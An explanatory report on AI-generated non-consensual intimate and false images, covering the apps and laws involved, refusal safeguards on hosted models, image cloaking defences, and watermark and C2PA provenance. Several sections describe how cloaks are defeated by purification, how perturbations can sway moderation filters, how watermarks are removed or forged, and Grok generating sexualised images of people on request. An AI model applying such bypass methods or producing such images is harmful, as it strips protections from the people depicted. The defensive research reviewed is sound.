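Medeiros and colleagues found that the promotion of nudification apps depends on small financial rewards. On a mainstream discussion site, two-thirds of the users who mentioned one of these apps also posted a referral link, which typically earned them free credits. When the most-mentioned app changed its terms so that it could cancel rewards and remove credits, mentions of it fell sharply. Some users moved to other apps, so the study doesn't show that fewer pictures were made overall.

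Pressure on the companies that image services rely on, such as payment processors, matters more for private individuals than removing celebrity models does. A service that works from one photograph can depict anyone, and losing its payment processor affects every customer at once.

### Laws against the pictures and the tools

Most of the relevant laws first covered the images and are only now being extended to the tools that make them. In the United States, the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish non-consensual intimate images, including AI-generated ones. Since 19 May 2026, it has also required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act's criminal provisions cover publishing such images and threatening to do so, although *Tracing the online networks behind AI-generated nude images*, a University of Florida article, says that the Act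 also criminalises creating them.

The Act doesn't make people liable for developing a nudification tool, promoting one or teaching others to use it, as Medeiros and colleagues observe. Some state laws go further. Arkansas Act 827, from April 2025, lets the state's attorney general sue the developer of an image generator that someone used for deepfakes if the generator lacked "reasonable safeguards". A court would have to decide whether a filter that users can switch off is reasonable.

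In the United Kingdom, the Online Safety Act 2023 made it an offence to share intimate deepfakes. Creating such an image, or asking someone to create it, became an offence under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which took effect on this point in early 2026, although Medeiros and colleagues describe the 2023 Act as covering generation. In January 2026, the government said it would use the Crime and Policing Bill to also ban the supply of nudification tools. British offences often take effect some time after Parliament passes them, so anyone relying on this ban would need to check its commencement date.

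Medeiros and colleagues report that the European Union has also taken steps to ban nudification systems under the AI Act but has deferred the measures until at least December 2027. That date is doubtful because the European Commission had proposed it for the Act's rules on high-risk systems. The paper may have confused the two provisions, and the ban could apply earlier. A separate EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise making sexual deepfakes and sharing them publicly without consent, where this is likely to cause serious harm.

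These laws work mainly by restricting distribution. They give app stores, hosts and payment companies a reason to drop a service, as Civitai's ban illustrates. They have less effect on anonymous individuals. People discussing the American law on the message board were mostly unconcerned. A member of the research team said in October 2026 that people were still posting such images there.

The laws also mostly cover sexual pictures. It is legal to distribute an open editor that can show a private individual, clothed, in a false scene. Other laws, such as those on defamation or harassment, usually apply only to what someone does with the picture.

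### If hosted models refuse, do people go elsewhere?

When a hosted service such as ChatGPT refuses to make a picture, the person who asked may be able to make it with a downloaded model instead. The service's safeguards then protect the victim only to the extent that the open model is worse, harder to use or unknown to that person.

Suppose that a fraction $s$ of refused users try an alternative and a fraction $q$ of those succeed. The refusal then prevents

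$$1 - sq$$

of the pictures it blocks. With $s = 0.5$ and $q = 0.8$ (again invented), it prevents 60% of them. As open tools become easier to use and more widely known, both numbers rise, and the benefit of refusing approaches zero.

Plenty of evidence shows that determined people use open models. Cui and colleagues used an automated detector to identify which models made the sexual content on the message board. It attributed 42.4% of the fully synthetic images to Stable Diffusion models and 66.5% of the videos to a single family of open video models. Hosted services may have refused some of these users, or the users may never have tried them.

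*Video Deepfake Abuse* argues that small obstacles still matter because many people are not determined to get around them, particularly since many perpetrators are teenagers with little technical skill. It calls the opposing view the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument. It cites research on piracy in which removing links from search results increased legal sales by 11% to 14%, although determined users could still find the files. The comparison is imperfect because films can be bought legally, while there is no legal alternative for someone who wants fake nude images of a classmate.

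Grok provides better evidence that an easy hosted tool increases the abuse even when people can download open models. Open models capable of undressing people in pictures had been available for more than three years when Grok began doing it on request. Cui and colleagues cite an estimate that Grok then produced 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, and *Video Deepfake Abuse* cites a count of 7,751 in the peak hour. Grok would have added little if everyone who wanted such pictures had already been using open models.

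These two figures are inconsistent, because 3 million in 11 days averages about 11,400 an hour. The counts must have used different methods or definitions, and not every image showed a real person who objected. Some users may also have switched from other tools. Even so, it's hard to believe people were already making pictures at anything like that rate elsewhere.

The message board also suggests that skill is an obstacle. Users posted 17,702 requests for pictures in the section that Medeiros and colleagues studied, and only 62 (0.4%) got a response that counted as fulfilling them. The true number could be higher because the researchers analysed only text and their software missed some replies, but most people who asked evidently did not get a picture that way. Most of the requests that named a type of target were for celebrities.

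Users had other options, including paid services and learning to make the pictures themselves. Of 71 named users who began posting pictures during the study, 40 had previously interacted with someone who shared instructions or files. This doesn't show that the help caused them to start, but it suggests that obstacles to making such pictures can be temporary.

Overall, the evidence favours keeping safeguards on hosted models. They probably prevent a lot of impulsive abuse, but less of the abuse by people willing to spend an evening looking for an alternative. Finding an alternative is much easier for clothed pictures, because an ordinary open editor can make them without anyone removing a safeguard.

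### The case for releasing the weights

Developers of open models don't regard misuse as a reason to stop releasing them. Black Forest Labs calls open research and development the "bedrock for competition, innovation, and security in AI". It says sharing models lets everyone from "kitchen table startups" to large companies build tools that the developer would never have thought of. It also says it is the only American or European laboratory releasing leading open image models, in competition with large Chinese technology firms. If it stopped, users would still have the Chinese models, which have weaker safeguards according to Black Forest Labs' own tests.

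*Video Deepfake Abuse* is far more critical of developers but agrees that open weights have important benefits. They prevent a few companies from controlling the technology and allow outsiders to study its safety. Most of the experiments on erasure and fine-tuning described above would have been impossible without them. The paper also notes that making consensual adult images requires almost the same abilities as making non-consensual ones, so suppressing those abilities also restricts people who have done nothing wrong. It concludes that developers should release models with better safeguards rather than keep all powerful models closed.

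This position seems fair for sexual content, where FLUX.2 suggests that a developer can greatly reduce the risk and keep the model competitive. It is less reassuring about other kinds of false pictures. One of the main reasons people want these editors is to put a person from an uploaded photo into a new scene, and nobody has proposed a way to block this for strangers while allowing it for the user's own family.

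One compromise is to release a model in stages. The developer first offers it as a hosted service, watches how people misuse it, and fixes what it can before publishing the weights. None of the ten video developers reported doing this. It would catch more problems before the weights are published, but it wouldn't help with problems that appear afterward.

### Copies that nobody can recall

A company that finds a flaw in a hosted model can fix it for every user the same day. Black Forest Labs acknowledges that it can't fully withdraw an open model after discovering a vulnerability. Its FLUX.2 [dev] page showed 223,253 downloads in one month. Some of those will have been repeat downloads, but the company can't delete any of the copies.

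Better safeguards in a new model don't make earlier models safer. Anyone who saved Stable Diffusion 1 in 2022 can still run it, along with every variant they saved before Civitai's ban. New releases will draw some users away from these older models, particularly if the new ones are much better, but abusers can keep using a capable model without safeguards for years.

Getting a picture removed from a website doesn't stop the person who made it from making another, because the model and the original photograph are still on that person's computer.

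## Can people protect their photographs before posting them?

A stranger with a downloaded editor usually still needs a photograph of the person they want to depict. Before posting photographs, people can apply image cloaking to them, which adds a barely visible perturbation that makes editing models handle the pictures badly. Cloaking doesn't depend on the cooperation of a developer, a provider or the person doing the editing.

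### Finding the perturbation

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SPIN*, define the task as an optimisation problem. Let $x$ be the photograph, $c$ an editing instruction and $G(x,c)$ the picture that the editor produces. The software looks for the change $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\ L\big(G(x+\delta,c),\,G(x,c)\big)\quad\text{with every}\quad |\delta_i|\le\epsilon$$

where $L$ measures how much the edit of the cloaked photograph differs from the edit of the original. Colour values in a digital picture run from 0 to 255. With a bound of $\epsilon = 4$, the cloak can change each value by at most 4, which is hard to see. Larger bounds allow stronger protection but eventually leave visible noise.

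These small changes can have a large effect because the software coordinates many of them. A 512 by 512 pixel picture has 786,432 colour values. If raising value $i$ by one unit shifts some quantity inside the network by $w_i$, then moving every value by $\epsilon$ in the right direction shifts that quantity by about $\epsilon\sum_i |w_i|$. Random noise of the same strength shifts it much less, because its contributions mostly cancel out.

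The software calculates whether to raise or lower each pixel value to increase $L$, changes all of them by a small step, cuts any change larger than $\epsilon$ back to $\epsilon$, and repeats. This process changes the pictures while the model's parameters stay fixed, the reverse of ordinary training.

A photograph's owner doesn't know what instruction a stranger will type, and tracing each pixel's effect through every round of denoising takes a lot of memory. Most methods therefore disrupt one part of the model that every edit uses.

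### From the encoder to attention

The first target was the image encoder, which compresses a photograph before the rest of the editor works on it. *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* (2023) introduced this approach under the name PhotoGuard. The cheaper of its two versions makes the compressed photograph resemble that of an uninformative picture $g$, such as a plain grey one:

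$$\min_{\delta}\ \|E(x+\delta)-E(g)\|^2$$

Here $E$ is the encoder. If this works, the editor receives little usable information about the person. The other version targets the finished picture the editor produces, which takes far more computation. The researchers accepted that eliminating malicious editing was impossible, and aimed to make it harder.

*Anti-DreamBooth* (2023) perturbs someone's photographs so that a model fine-tuned on them with DreamBooth produces poor pictures of that person. In a test with four training photographs, the protection still worked when two were unperturbed, but it weakened when more were.

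Cloaks against fine-tuning do little against editors that work from a reference image. In *DeContext as Defense*, Shen, Cui and Yang (2025) first tried to increase the ordinary training error of one such editor, FLUX.1 Kontext, but this produced only mild blur and odd lighting, and the face stayed clear. They then removed the model's attention from the output to the photograph, and the person disappeared from the result. Ge and colleagues found something similar in experiments on FLUX.2.

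DeContext, a cloak by Shen and colleagues, minimises the average share of attention from the output's tokens to the photograph's tokens. At each of 800 steps, it picks one of 60 instructions at random so that the protection doesn't depend on how one instruction is worded.

The researchers tested the cloak on 50 people from each of two face collections. When the request was for "a photo of this person", the cloak reduced the output's average similarity to the real face from 0.78 to 0.16 in one collection and from 0.79 to 0.12 in the other. The output still showed a face, but it was someone else's. The cloak worked less well for some requests, such as a picture of the person looking at a mirror, where similarity fell only from 0.72 to 0.36.

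SPIN, Gu and colleagues' method, comes closer to the original optimisation problem. It predicts the finished edit from an early stage of denoising and pushes several of these predictions away from the normal result. On instructions not used to make the cloak, it spoiled 85% of edits on Stable Diffusion 3 and 91% on InstructPix2Pix, according to two AI judges. Both editors are older than FLUX.2.

### VETO

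DeContext reduces the total attention to the photograph, but what remains can still fall on the most informative parts. Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues (2026), in *VETO*, scatter the attention instead. Let $A_{ij}$ be the share of attention that token $i$ of one picture gives to token $j$ of the other. Their cloak maximises the entropy

$$H=-\sum_i\sum_j A_{ij}\log A_{ij}$$

in both directions, from output to photograph and from photograph to output.

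Suppose one output token gives 40% of its attention to the photograph. If all of this goes to a single patch, the token adds 0.37 to the entropy. If it spreads evenly over 100 patches, the token adds 2.21. The photograph gets the same total share of attention in both cases, but in the second the token receives an average of skin, hair and wallpaper instead of the detail needed.

The software uses an empty instruction, so it doesn't have to predict what a stranger might ask for. It also uses a noisy copy of the photograph in place of the unfinished edit.

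To test the method, the researchers built VetoBench, a set of 300 editing tasks with synthetic pictures. A third of the tasks are ordinary edits, a third would damage an invented person's reputation, and a third add graphic violence. Half of the tasks change the existing scene, and half move the subject into a new one. An AI judge decided whether each edit had succeeded.

On FLUX.2, a cloak with $\epsilon = 4$ reduced the success rate of edits from 81.0% to 3.3%. Human raters saw a similar drop, from 89% to 4%. According to the AI judge, edits that moved the subject into a new scene still succeeded 6.0% of the time, compared with 0.7% for changes to the existing scene. Two of the 100 reputational edits, the kind closest to what a private individual has to fear, succeeded. In a smaller test with 40 real photographs, the number of successful edits fell from 30 to one.

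These results are impressive, but an edit could also count as a failure because it had ugly artefacts or ignored part of the request, so the person may still have been recognisable in some of the failed edits.

A stranger can also try again. When Grebe and colleagues made five attempts at each task with the same instruction, the share of tasks with at least one success rose from 3.3% to 7.3%. If the attempts had been independent, the share would have been about 16%, so the successes must have been concentrated in certain tasks.

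Cloaking one picture took about 70 seconds and 34 gigabytes of memory on a data-centre graphics card. Few home computers have a card with that much memory, so most people would have to send their unprotected photographs to someone else's server.

### What posting does to a cloak

All these figures apply only if the stranger edits the exact file the owner produced. Social networks commonly compress and resize uploads, and compression discards faint detail that people don't notice, which is the same kind of detail that makes up a cloak.

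Grebe and colleagues also made a tougher version of VETO by optimising the cloak over randomly cropped, resized, rotated and compressed copies of the photograph. The table gives the success rate of edits to cloaked photographs as a percentage of the rate for uncloaked photographs processed the same way. The last column shows how much the cloak changes the photograph's appearance, where 0 means no change.

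| Cloak | No processing | Cropping | Compression | Compression, then resizing | Purification | Visible change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, $\epsilon = 4$ | 4% | 96% | 99% | 102% | 98% | 0.054 |
| Tougher, $\epsilon = 8$ | 3% | 30% | 49% | 55% | 94% | 0.190 |
| Tougher, $\epsilon = 16$ | 2% | 10% | 10% | 16% | 53% | 0.420 |

The cloak that produced the 3.3% result is almost useless after any of this processing. The researchers compress and then resize the images to roughly imitate what a social network does. After both steps, the tougher cloak with $\epsilon = 8$ still prevents nearly half of the edits. The one with $\epsilon = 16$ does much better, but it visibly alters the picture, and many people would not want to post a holiday photo changed in that way.

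A social network could avoid some of the damage by adding the cloak after it compresses the picture. *Anti-DreamBooth* suggests that social media could adopt its protection with lawmakers' support. Cloaking after compression wouldn't help much if someone then took a screenshot or shared the picture through another app.

Purification is an attempt to remove a cloak, usually with another image model. It defeated the $\epsilon = 8$ version of VETO almost completely and the $\epsilon = 16$ version about half the time. Earlier cloaks did no better. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) found that tools for protecting artists' styles, with millions of downloads, gave a false sense of security. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need* (Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) reports that general-purpose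 image models overcame all six schemes tested.

In their survey *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain that the owner of a photograph has to commit to a cloak when posting it and can't revise the cloak afterwards, while an attacker can study the photograph for as long as they like. They also find that researchers have validated most protections of this kind mainly against attackers who adapt to them weakly or not at all.

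Accidental damage is the bigger problem when a pupil wants to embarrass a classmate, because the pupil may never have heard of cloaking but could still defeat a weak cloak without knowing it was there.

### Testing cloaks against nudification

VetoBench doesn't include nudification, but in *BODYBENCH*, Qiwei, Abdel Magid and colleagues (2026) tested four older cloaks against it, using inpainting with Stable Diffusion 1.5. To avoid undressing real people, they generated 648 pictures of clothed adults. Their defence score runs from 0 to 1, and a high score means detectors found little nudity or exposed skin in the edited picture.

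Only one of the four cloaks, AdvPaint, did very well, scoring 0.951 when the edited region exactly matched the one the defender had assumed. Its score fell to 0.739, then 0.457, then 0.283 as the edited region differed more from the assumed one. The first figure is unrealistic because an owner can't know which region a stranger will mark.

The cloak still had some effect, since cloaked photographs scored 0.283 and uncloaked photographs edited in the same way scored a worse 0.110. PhotoGuard showed no such benefit under the ideal condition, where it scored 0.328 and uncloaked photographs scored 0.489.

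Earlier studies had reported much better results, partly because they tested different edits. A typical task was to put a man at a gaming convention, which replaces the background but keeps the person, whereas nudification replaces the body and keeps the face and surroundings.

The usual measures of success were also misleading. Many studies used the peak signal-to-noise ratio,

$$\text{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

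where MSE is the average squared difference between the edit of the cloaked photograph and the edit of the original. A low value means that the two edits differ, which the studies counted as successful protection. But suppose that both edits show the person undressed, one in front of a green wall and the other in front of a blue one. The PSNR would be low even though the cloak had prevented nothing.

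In BodyBench, PSNR was barely correlated with the defence score (−0.16, where −1 would be ideal). The result was similar for SSIM, which compares local structure (−0.18). CLIP similarity, another common measure, scores how well a picture matches a text. Its correlation was stronger, at −0.55, but it is also affected by factors such as pose and background. Kang and colleagues' protection score for tamper-resistant models also measures how different two edits look, so it could mislead in the same way.

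The new score is also imperfect, because noise from a cloak can make the detectors overlook exposed skin. Some cloaks may therefore be even less effective than they appear.

The BodyBench and VETO results are compatible because they cover different defences, models and edits. PhotoGuard, which both teams tested, shows how much these differences matter. Grebe and colleagues recomputed it for FLUX.2 with $\epsilon = 12$, and it reduced the success rate on VetoBench to 12%. In BodyBench, it was worse than no cloak. Neither team tested VETO against nudification, so people mainly worried about that have little reason to rely on it yet. Qiwei and colleagues also left out purification, which would probably have lowered their scores further.

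### Unfamiliar editors

The software needs a copy of the editor to compute a VETO cloak, but a stranger may use a different editor. This isn't a serious problem within one family of models. Cloaks computed on a compressed version of FLUX.2 kept the success rate at 6.0% or lower on the full version, a faster version, one with a style add-on and a smaller model. With $\epsilon = 12$, a single cloak computed for both FLUX.2 and an unrelated editor, FIBO-Edit, reduced the success rate to 1.7% on FLUX.2 and 7.7% on FIBO-Edit, but it changed the picture much more visibly than the standard cloak.

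Some newer editors can be harder to disrupt because they have two image encoders, one for understanding a photograph and one for redrawing it. In *Cross-Branch Conflict as a Shield*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) studied one of these editors, BAGEL, with pictures of 20 people. They found that when a cloak was aimed at one encoder, the other could still supply information about the face.

When BAGEL was prompted to show the person holding flowers, the similarity was 0.68 without a cloak, 0.58 with a cloak aimed at the first encoder, and 0.30 with PhotoGuard, which disrupts the second. Tan and colleagues' own cloak, which attacks both encoders and the agreement between them, reduced the similarity to 0.00, though the image-quality scores suggest that it did so by ruining the whole picture.

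Providers of hosted editors keep their models' parameters secret, so people cannot use those parameters to compute a cloak. In *MIRAGE*, Nasery, Kumar and colleagues (2026) computed several older cloaks on an open FLUX.2 model and found that they had little effect on hosted editors from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Finding a cloak by querying such a service would take thousands of requests and cost more than $50 per picture.

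MIRAGE makes the photograph trigger the service's own moderation instead. The researchers can't see the filter, so they use a set of public image-recognition models $F_i$ in its place, along with a set $T$ of examples of prohibited content. The cloak solves

$$\max_{\delta}\ \sum_i \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{y\in T}\cos\big(F_i(x+\delta),\,F_i(y)\big)$$

with the usual limit on $\delta$. To a person, the result still looks like an ordinary portrait, but to these models it resembles sexually explicit material. If the service's filter makes the same mistake, it rejects the photograph whatever the user asks for.

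In June 2026, with $\epsilon = 16$, more than 88% of edits failed this way on each of the three services. The protection also survived ordinary processing much better than VETO did. The lowest refusal rate was 72%, on OpenAI's editor after the kind of cropping social networks use for previews. But an opponent who used public models to counteract the cloak reduced the refusal rate to 12.5% on Google's and xAI's editors. The cloak gave very little protection against an editor running on the stranger's own computer, because there is no filter to trigger. Nasery and colleagues report promising early results from combining this cloak with one like PhotoGuard.

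MIRAGE depends on a filter error that providers have good reason to fix. If a faint perturbation can make a filter block a harmless photograph, a similar one might get a prohibited photograph past it. Results for xAI's editor changed considerably during June, perhaps because the company updated its filter without announcing it.

Social networks also scan uploads for sexual content. If one used a similar filter, the same false alarms might lead it to remove the portrait or penalise the owner's account. Nasery and colleagues tested only editing services, so it isn't clear how often this would happen.

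### Photographs without a cloak

A cloak protects only the copy that carries it. *BlurGuard* (2025) points out that once an unprotected copy is public, anyone can edit that one instead. Many adults already have years of photographs online. Someone who replaced 49 out of 50 with cloaked versions would still be exposed, because current editing models need only one uncloaked photograph. They also couldn't replace copies that other people had saved.

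Cloaking is more useful to a person who has posted very little, such as a teenager opening a first account. But the teenager's friends, school and sports club take pictures too, and all of them would have to cloak theirs. A former partner may also have hundreds of uncloaked originals on a phone, and a stranger can take a new photograph in the street.

A cloak also doesn't stop people from editing a photograph by hand, which is slower but has always been possible.

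Future models are another risk, because a photograph can stay online for decades. The owner can choose a cloak that works on today's editors but can't test it on future ones. Zhang and colleagues argue that the sensitivity to faint signals is common to all models trained in the usual way, and that a decade of new designs hasn't removed it. If they are right, researchers will probably be able to make cloaks for future editors too, but these would protect only new photographs, not those already posted with an older cloak.

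## What do watermarks and provenance labels do for the person depicted?

Watermarks and provenance labels take effect only after someone has made a picture. They can show that an AI system produced or edited it, and they sometimes help to trace it, but they don't prevent the depiction.

How much a watermark or label helps the person depicted depends on why the picture is harmful. A false picture of a recovering alcoholic holding a beer harms him mostly while his family believes it, so good evidence that it is synthetic could undo much of the harm. But a fake nude picture of a pupil humiliates her even if all her classmates know that software made it.

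### Hiding a message in the pixels

A watermark is a hidden signal in an image's pixels that a detector can read. A simple textbook scheme stores a 48-bit message in a 512 by 512 picture by assigning 16,384 of the picture's 786,432 colour values to each bit. The generator and the detector share a secret pattern $w$ of +1s and −1s. To store a bit $b$, which is either +1 or −1, the generator adds $b\,w_i$ to each colour value $x_i$ in that bit's share. The signal can be invisible because no value changes by more than 1 on a scale of 0 to 255.

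To read the bit, the detector multiplies each value by the pattern and adds up the results:

$$S=\sum_i w_i\,(x_i+b\,w_i)=16{,}384\,b+\sum_i w_i x_i$$

The mark's contributions to $S$ all have the same sign, while the picture's mostly cancel out. If the detector first subtracts the picture's average colour value, and the values typically lie 50 away from that average, the part of the picture's contributions that doesn't cancel is about $50\times\sqrt{16{,}384}=6{,}400$. The sign of $S$ then gives the right bit about 99.5% of the time.

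The detector compares the 48 bits with the message it expects. Suppose that it reports a watermark when at least 41 of them match. In an unmarked picture, each bit should match half the time by chance. If the bits behave like independent tosses of a fair coin, the probability of a false alarm is

$$\sum_{k=41}^{48}\binom{48}{k}\,2^{-48}=\frac{87{,}825{,}941}{2^{48}}\approx 3\times10^{-7}$$

or about 31 false alarms in 100 million unmarked pictures.

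The detector can still recognize a marked picture when up to seven of the watermark's bits are wrong. If each bit has a 90% chance of being right after compression, the detector finds about 90% of marked pictures, but at 80% it finds only 23%.

Real detectors don't fit the coin-toss assumption well, as Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, point out. They prefer to compare a picture's detection score $s$ with the scores $s_i$ of $n$ pictures that they know are unmarked:

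$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of } s_i \ge s}{n+1}$$

A small $p$ means that few unmarked pictures score as high as the one being tested. Estimating $p$ this way requires no theory about the bits, but it requires many unmarked pictures. With 999 of them, $p$ can't fall below one in 1,000. A developer would need more than three million to support the figure of 3 in 10 million.

### SynthID

SynthID is Google DeepMind's watermark. Instead of a fixed pattern, it uses two neural networks, an encoder $f$ that adds the mark to a finished picture and a decoder $g$ that looks for it. Gowal and colleagues describe the training problem as

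$$\min_{f,g}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(g(\tau(f(x))),+1)+\ell(g(\tau(x)),-1)\big]\quad\text{with}\quad d(x,f(x))\le\epsilon$$

where $\tau$ is a random edit such as cropping or compression, $\ell$ penalises wrong answers, and $d$ measures how visible the mark is. The first term trains the networks to find the mark after an edit, and the second trains them not to find it in unmarked pictures. A more visible mark would be easier to detect and could hold a longer message, so the developer has to trade these goals against each other.

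Image cloaks are also faint perturbations, and compression often destroys them. Watermarking is easier because the developer trains both the network that writes the signal and the one that reads it, whereas a cloak has to disrupt a model that somebody else built.

The published tests cover SynthID-O, a version for partner companies that hides 136 bits in a 512 by 512 pixel picture. Gowal and colleagues applied 30 kinds of everyday edits to 10,000 photographs and set the detector to wrongly flag 0.1% of unmarked pictures. It found 99.98% of the marks on average. With each edit at its harshest setting, it found 99.72%, compared with 83.37% for the next best system. The developer ran these tests, and none of the 30 edits was an attempt to remove the mark.

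Reading a watermark's full message is harder than detecting the watermark. Under the harshest edits, the decoder got 98.07% of the bits right. If the errors were independent, it would recover all 136 bits only about 7% of the time. The true rate is probably higher because the errors probably cluster in certain pictures, and a developer can repeat information in the message to correct for them. But a picture could still keep a detectable watermark and lose the details of where it came from.

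### A signed record in the file

Provenance metadata is a signed record attached to an image file, usually in the format of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The record, called a manifest, lists information such as which camera or AI system produced the picture and any later edits. The software that writes the manifest computes a cryptographic hash of the picture, a short code that changes if even one byte of the picture changes, and then signs the record with a private key. Anyone can use the signer's certificate to check that the record and the picture still match.

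When someone edits the picture in a program that supports C2PA, the program can add a new manifest that refers to the old one. The file then carries a history, which is much more informative than a watermark. The format is also used outside AI. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the first consumer camera to support it was a Leica released in October 2023.

The record is easy to lose. It is stored in the file beside the pixels, so a screenshot doesn't copy it. Most social networks write a new file for each upload and discard the old metadata. Even if a program keeps the manifest, re-saving the picture changes its bytes, and the hash no longer matches. Nemecek, He and colleagues note in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) that this happens even when the picture looks the same.

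A watermark can help recover a picture's lost provenance record by pointing to a copy in a database. Awan and Collomosse recommend also checking a visual fingerprint of the picture, because someone could have copied the watermark from another picture. Recovery works only if somebody stored a copy of the record.

### Who marks their pictures

OpenAI has attached C2PA metadata to its generated images since 2024. In May 2026, it added SynthID watermarks so that a signal could remain if the metadata was lost, as OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains. OpenAI uses both on images from ChatGPT Images 2.5.

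Google opened its SynthID Detector website to the public on 7 October, the day it published Kohli's *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (2026). The website can detect marks from partners including OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, with Apple to follow, according to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*. Google has also named the audio company ElevenLabs as an adopter. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* that, by May, Google had said over 100 billion images and videos were marked.

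A private individual can upload a suspicious picture to check whether it was made with AI, but they need a Google, Apple or OpenAI account (Simons, 2026, *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*). Google deletes the upload after the check but keeps a signature of it for 24 hours. Some people will understandably still hesitate to send an intimate picture to a technology company.

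A positive result means that an AI system probably generated or edited the picture. For still images, the website doesn't show which part has changed. A real holiday photograph brightened with an editor that adds a watermark could get the same result as an entirely generated scene. Gowal and colleagues list watermarks that cover only part of a picture as a problem for future work.

A negative result is even less informative, because the picture may come from a company that doesn't use SynthID, it may be older than the mark, or heavy editing may have damaged the signal. Google says in its FAQ that the detector can give a false alarm in very rare cases, but Rijo found no published accuracy figures for the website. If it ran at the 0.1% false-alarm rate from the SynthID-O tests, a million checks of unmarked pictures would produce about 1,000 false alarms.

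*Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) reports a small outside test of OpenAI's checker on 400 images. The checker found SynthID in only 36 of the AI-generated images and in none of the others. Most of the AI-generated images had no mark because OpenAI was still introducing the system. The lack of false alarms is encouraging, but the test also shows that many pictures made before a company adopts a watermark remain in circulation without one.

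Adoption of watermarks and provenance labels is still far from complete. Nemecek and colleagues cite an audit in which only 38% of AI image generators had adequate watermarking and 18% used C2PA-style labels. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID* points out that OpenAI's measures can't do anything about images from less scrupulous companies.

### The duty to mark in Europe

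Article 50 of the EU's AI Act now requires providers of generative systems to mark their output in a machine-readable way, as far as this is technically feasible. It also requires those who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial, with lighter rules for satire and art.

The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for both duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the marking deadline to 2 February 2027 for systems already on the market, so the deadline for an older service depends on the amendment as adopted. A voluntary code of practice explains how companies can comply. Massin's *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (2026) announced on 24 July that Google was signing the code.

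The disclosure duty won't help in many of the cases that matter most to private individuals, because it doesn't apply to personal, non-professional use. It doesn't cover a pupil who makes a deepfake of a classmate, although other laws may apply. The marking duty still covers the company whose service the pupil used.

The duties to watermark and label a picture concern its artificial origin, not whether the person in it consented. Origin and consent are easy to confuse. In a pilot test by Ren, labelling a portrait as AI-generated led some systems to wrongly approve using it without permission.

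### Can someone remove the mark?

Theory gives strong reason to expect that a determined person can remove a watermark. In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved that no watermark can withstand an attacker who can judge whether an altered picture is as good as the original and can make small random changes that often preserve its quality.

The proof treats watermark removal as a random walk through the set of all high-quality pictures. Each small change that preserves quality moves the picture further from the original, until it is almost a random member of the set. A detector with few false alarms can flag only a small share of that set, so the final picture is very unlikely to carry the mark, even if the attacker knows nothing about how the watermark works.

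In this proof, "good" means good as a response to the original request. A cheating student, for example, only needs an essay that would get the same grade. Someone who wants to humiliate a particular neighbour has less freedom, because the final picture must still show her. But a vast number of slightly different pictures would show her in the same scene, so this restriction probably slows watermark removal without making it impossible.

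Zhang and colleagues removed all five watermarks they tested, three for text and two for images, with little loss of quality. They still consider weaker watermarks useful for making deception harder and for tracing exact copies.

Methods for removing watermarks vary widely in how often they succeed. *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that one method removed the mark from two of 186 pictures (1.1%) and another from 334 of 500 (66.8%). Both left statistical traces that a specially trained detector could recognise. These traces could help an investigator show that someone had tampered with a picture, but they wouldn't show what it had looked like before.

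SynthID can also be removed. In a test on 20 pictures, *MarkNull* (2026) found that it resisted one removal method completely but failed against stronger ones. The sample is too small to give more than a rough idea of how reliably removal works.

Watermarks can also be forged. If someone could add SynthID to a genuine photograph of their own misconduct, they could dismiss the photograph as AI-generated, and a victim of abuse might lose important evidence. Nemecek and colleagues cite demonstrations in which researchers transferred open-source watermarks from one picture to another, but give no success rate. Google tries to prevent this by making each mark depend on the picture's content, so that a mark copied to another picture shouldn't work. Gowal and colleagues also suggest trusting a mark only if the picture matches a stored fingerprint of one that Google generated.

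Watermark developers acknowledge that determined attackers can succeed. Gowal and colleagues write that perfect security is impossible and that they have tried to make the main attacks difficult and expensive. They keep the networks private, test them against known attacks, and can update the decoder when new attacks appear, but they can't update the marks in pictures people have already downloaded. OpenAI also says that "no detection method is foolproof", and it treats its checker's result as inconclusive when the checker finds no signal.

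This is a reasonable defence of watermarks as a tool for labelling large numbers of pictures, because most people who share a picture don't try to remove the watermark. It is weaker for a private individual with one determined harasser, who only has to remove one mark or use a system that doesn't add one.

### A valid record that misleads

Companies often present C2PA records and watermarks as two layers of protection because they fail in different ways, but a checker that reads only one can miss a contradiction with the other. To demonstrate this, Nemecek and colleagues watermarked 500 AI-generated pictures as synthetic, then attached to each a validly signed C2PA record that described it as an ordinary edited image and didn't mention AI. The C2PA specification allows this because it doesn't require the signer to declare that a picture came from a generator.

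Each layer passed its own check. The signature proved that nobody had changed the record since the researchers signed it, but not that the record was true. The table shows what a checker can conclude from both layers.

| C2PA record | AI watermark | Reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| None, or invalid | Not found | Nothing about the picture's origin |
| None, or invalid | Found | A participating AI system probably made or edited it |
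| Valid | Not found | Only the signer's word supports the stated history |
| Valid, declares AI | Found | The two signals agree |
| Valid, doesn't mention AI | Found | The record leaves out something important |

By checking the watermark and the provenance label together, the researchers sorted all 3,500 test images correctly, including 1,500 that they had compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot before signing. Checking both takes little extra work, and public detectors should do it.

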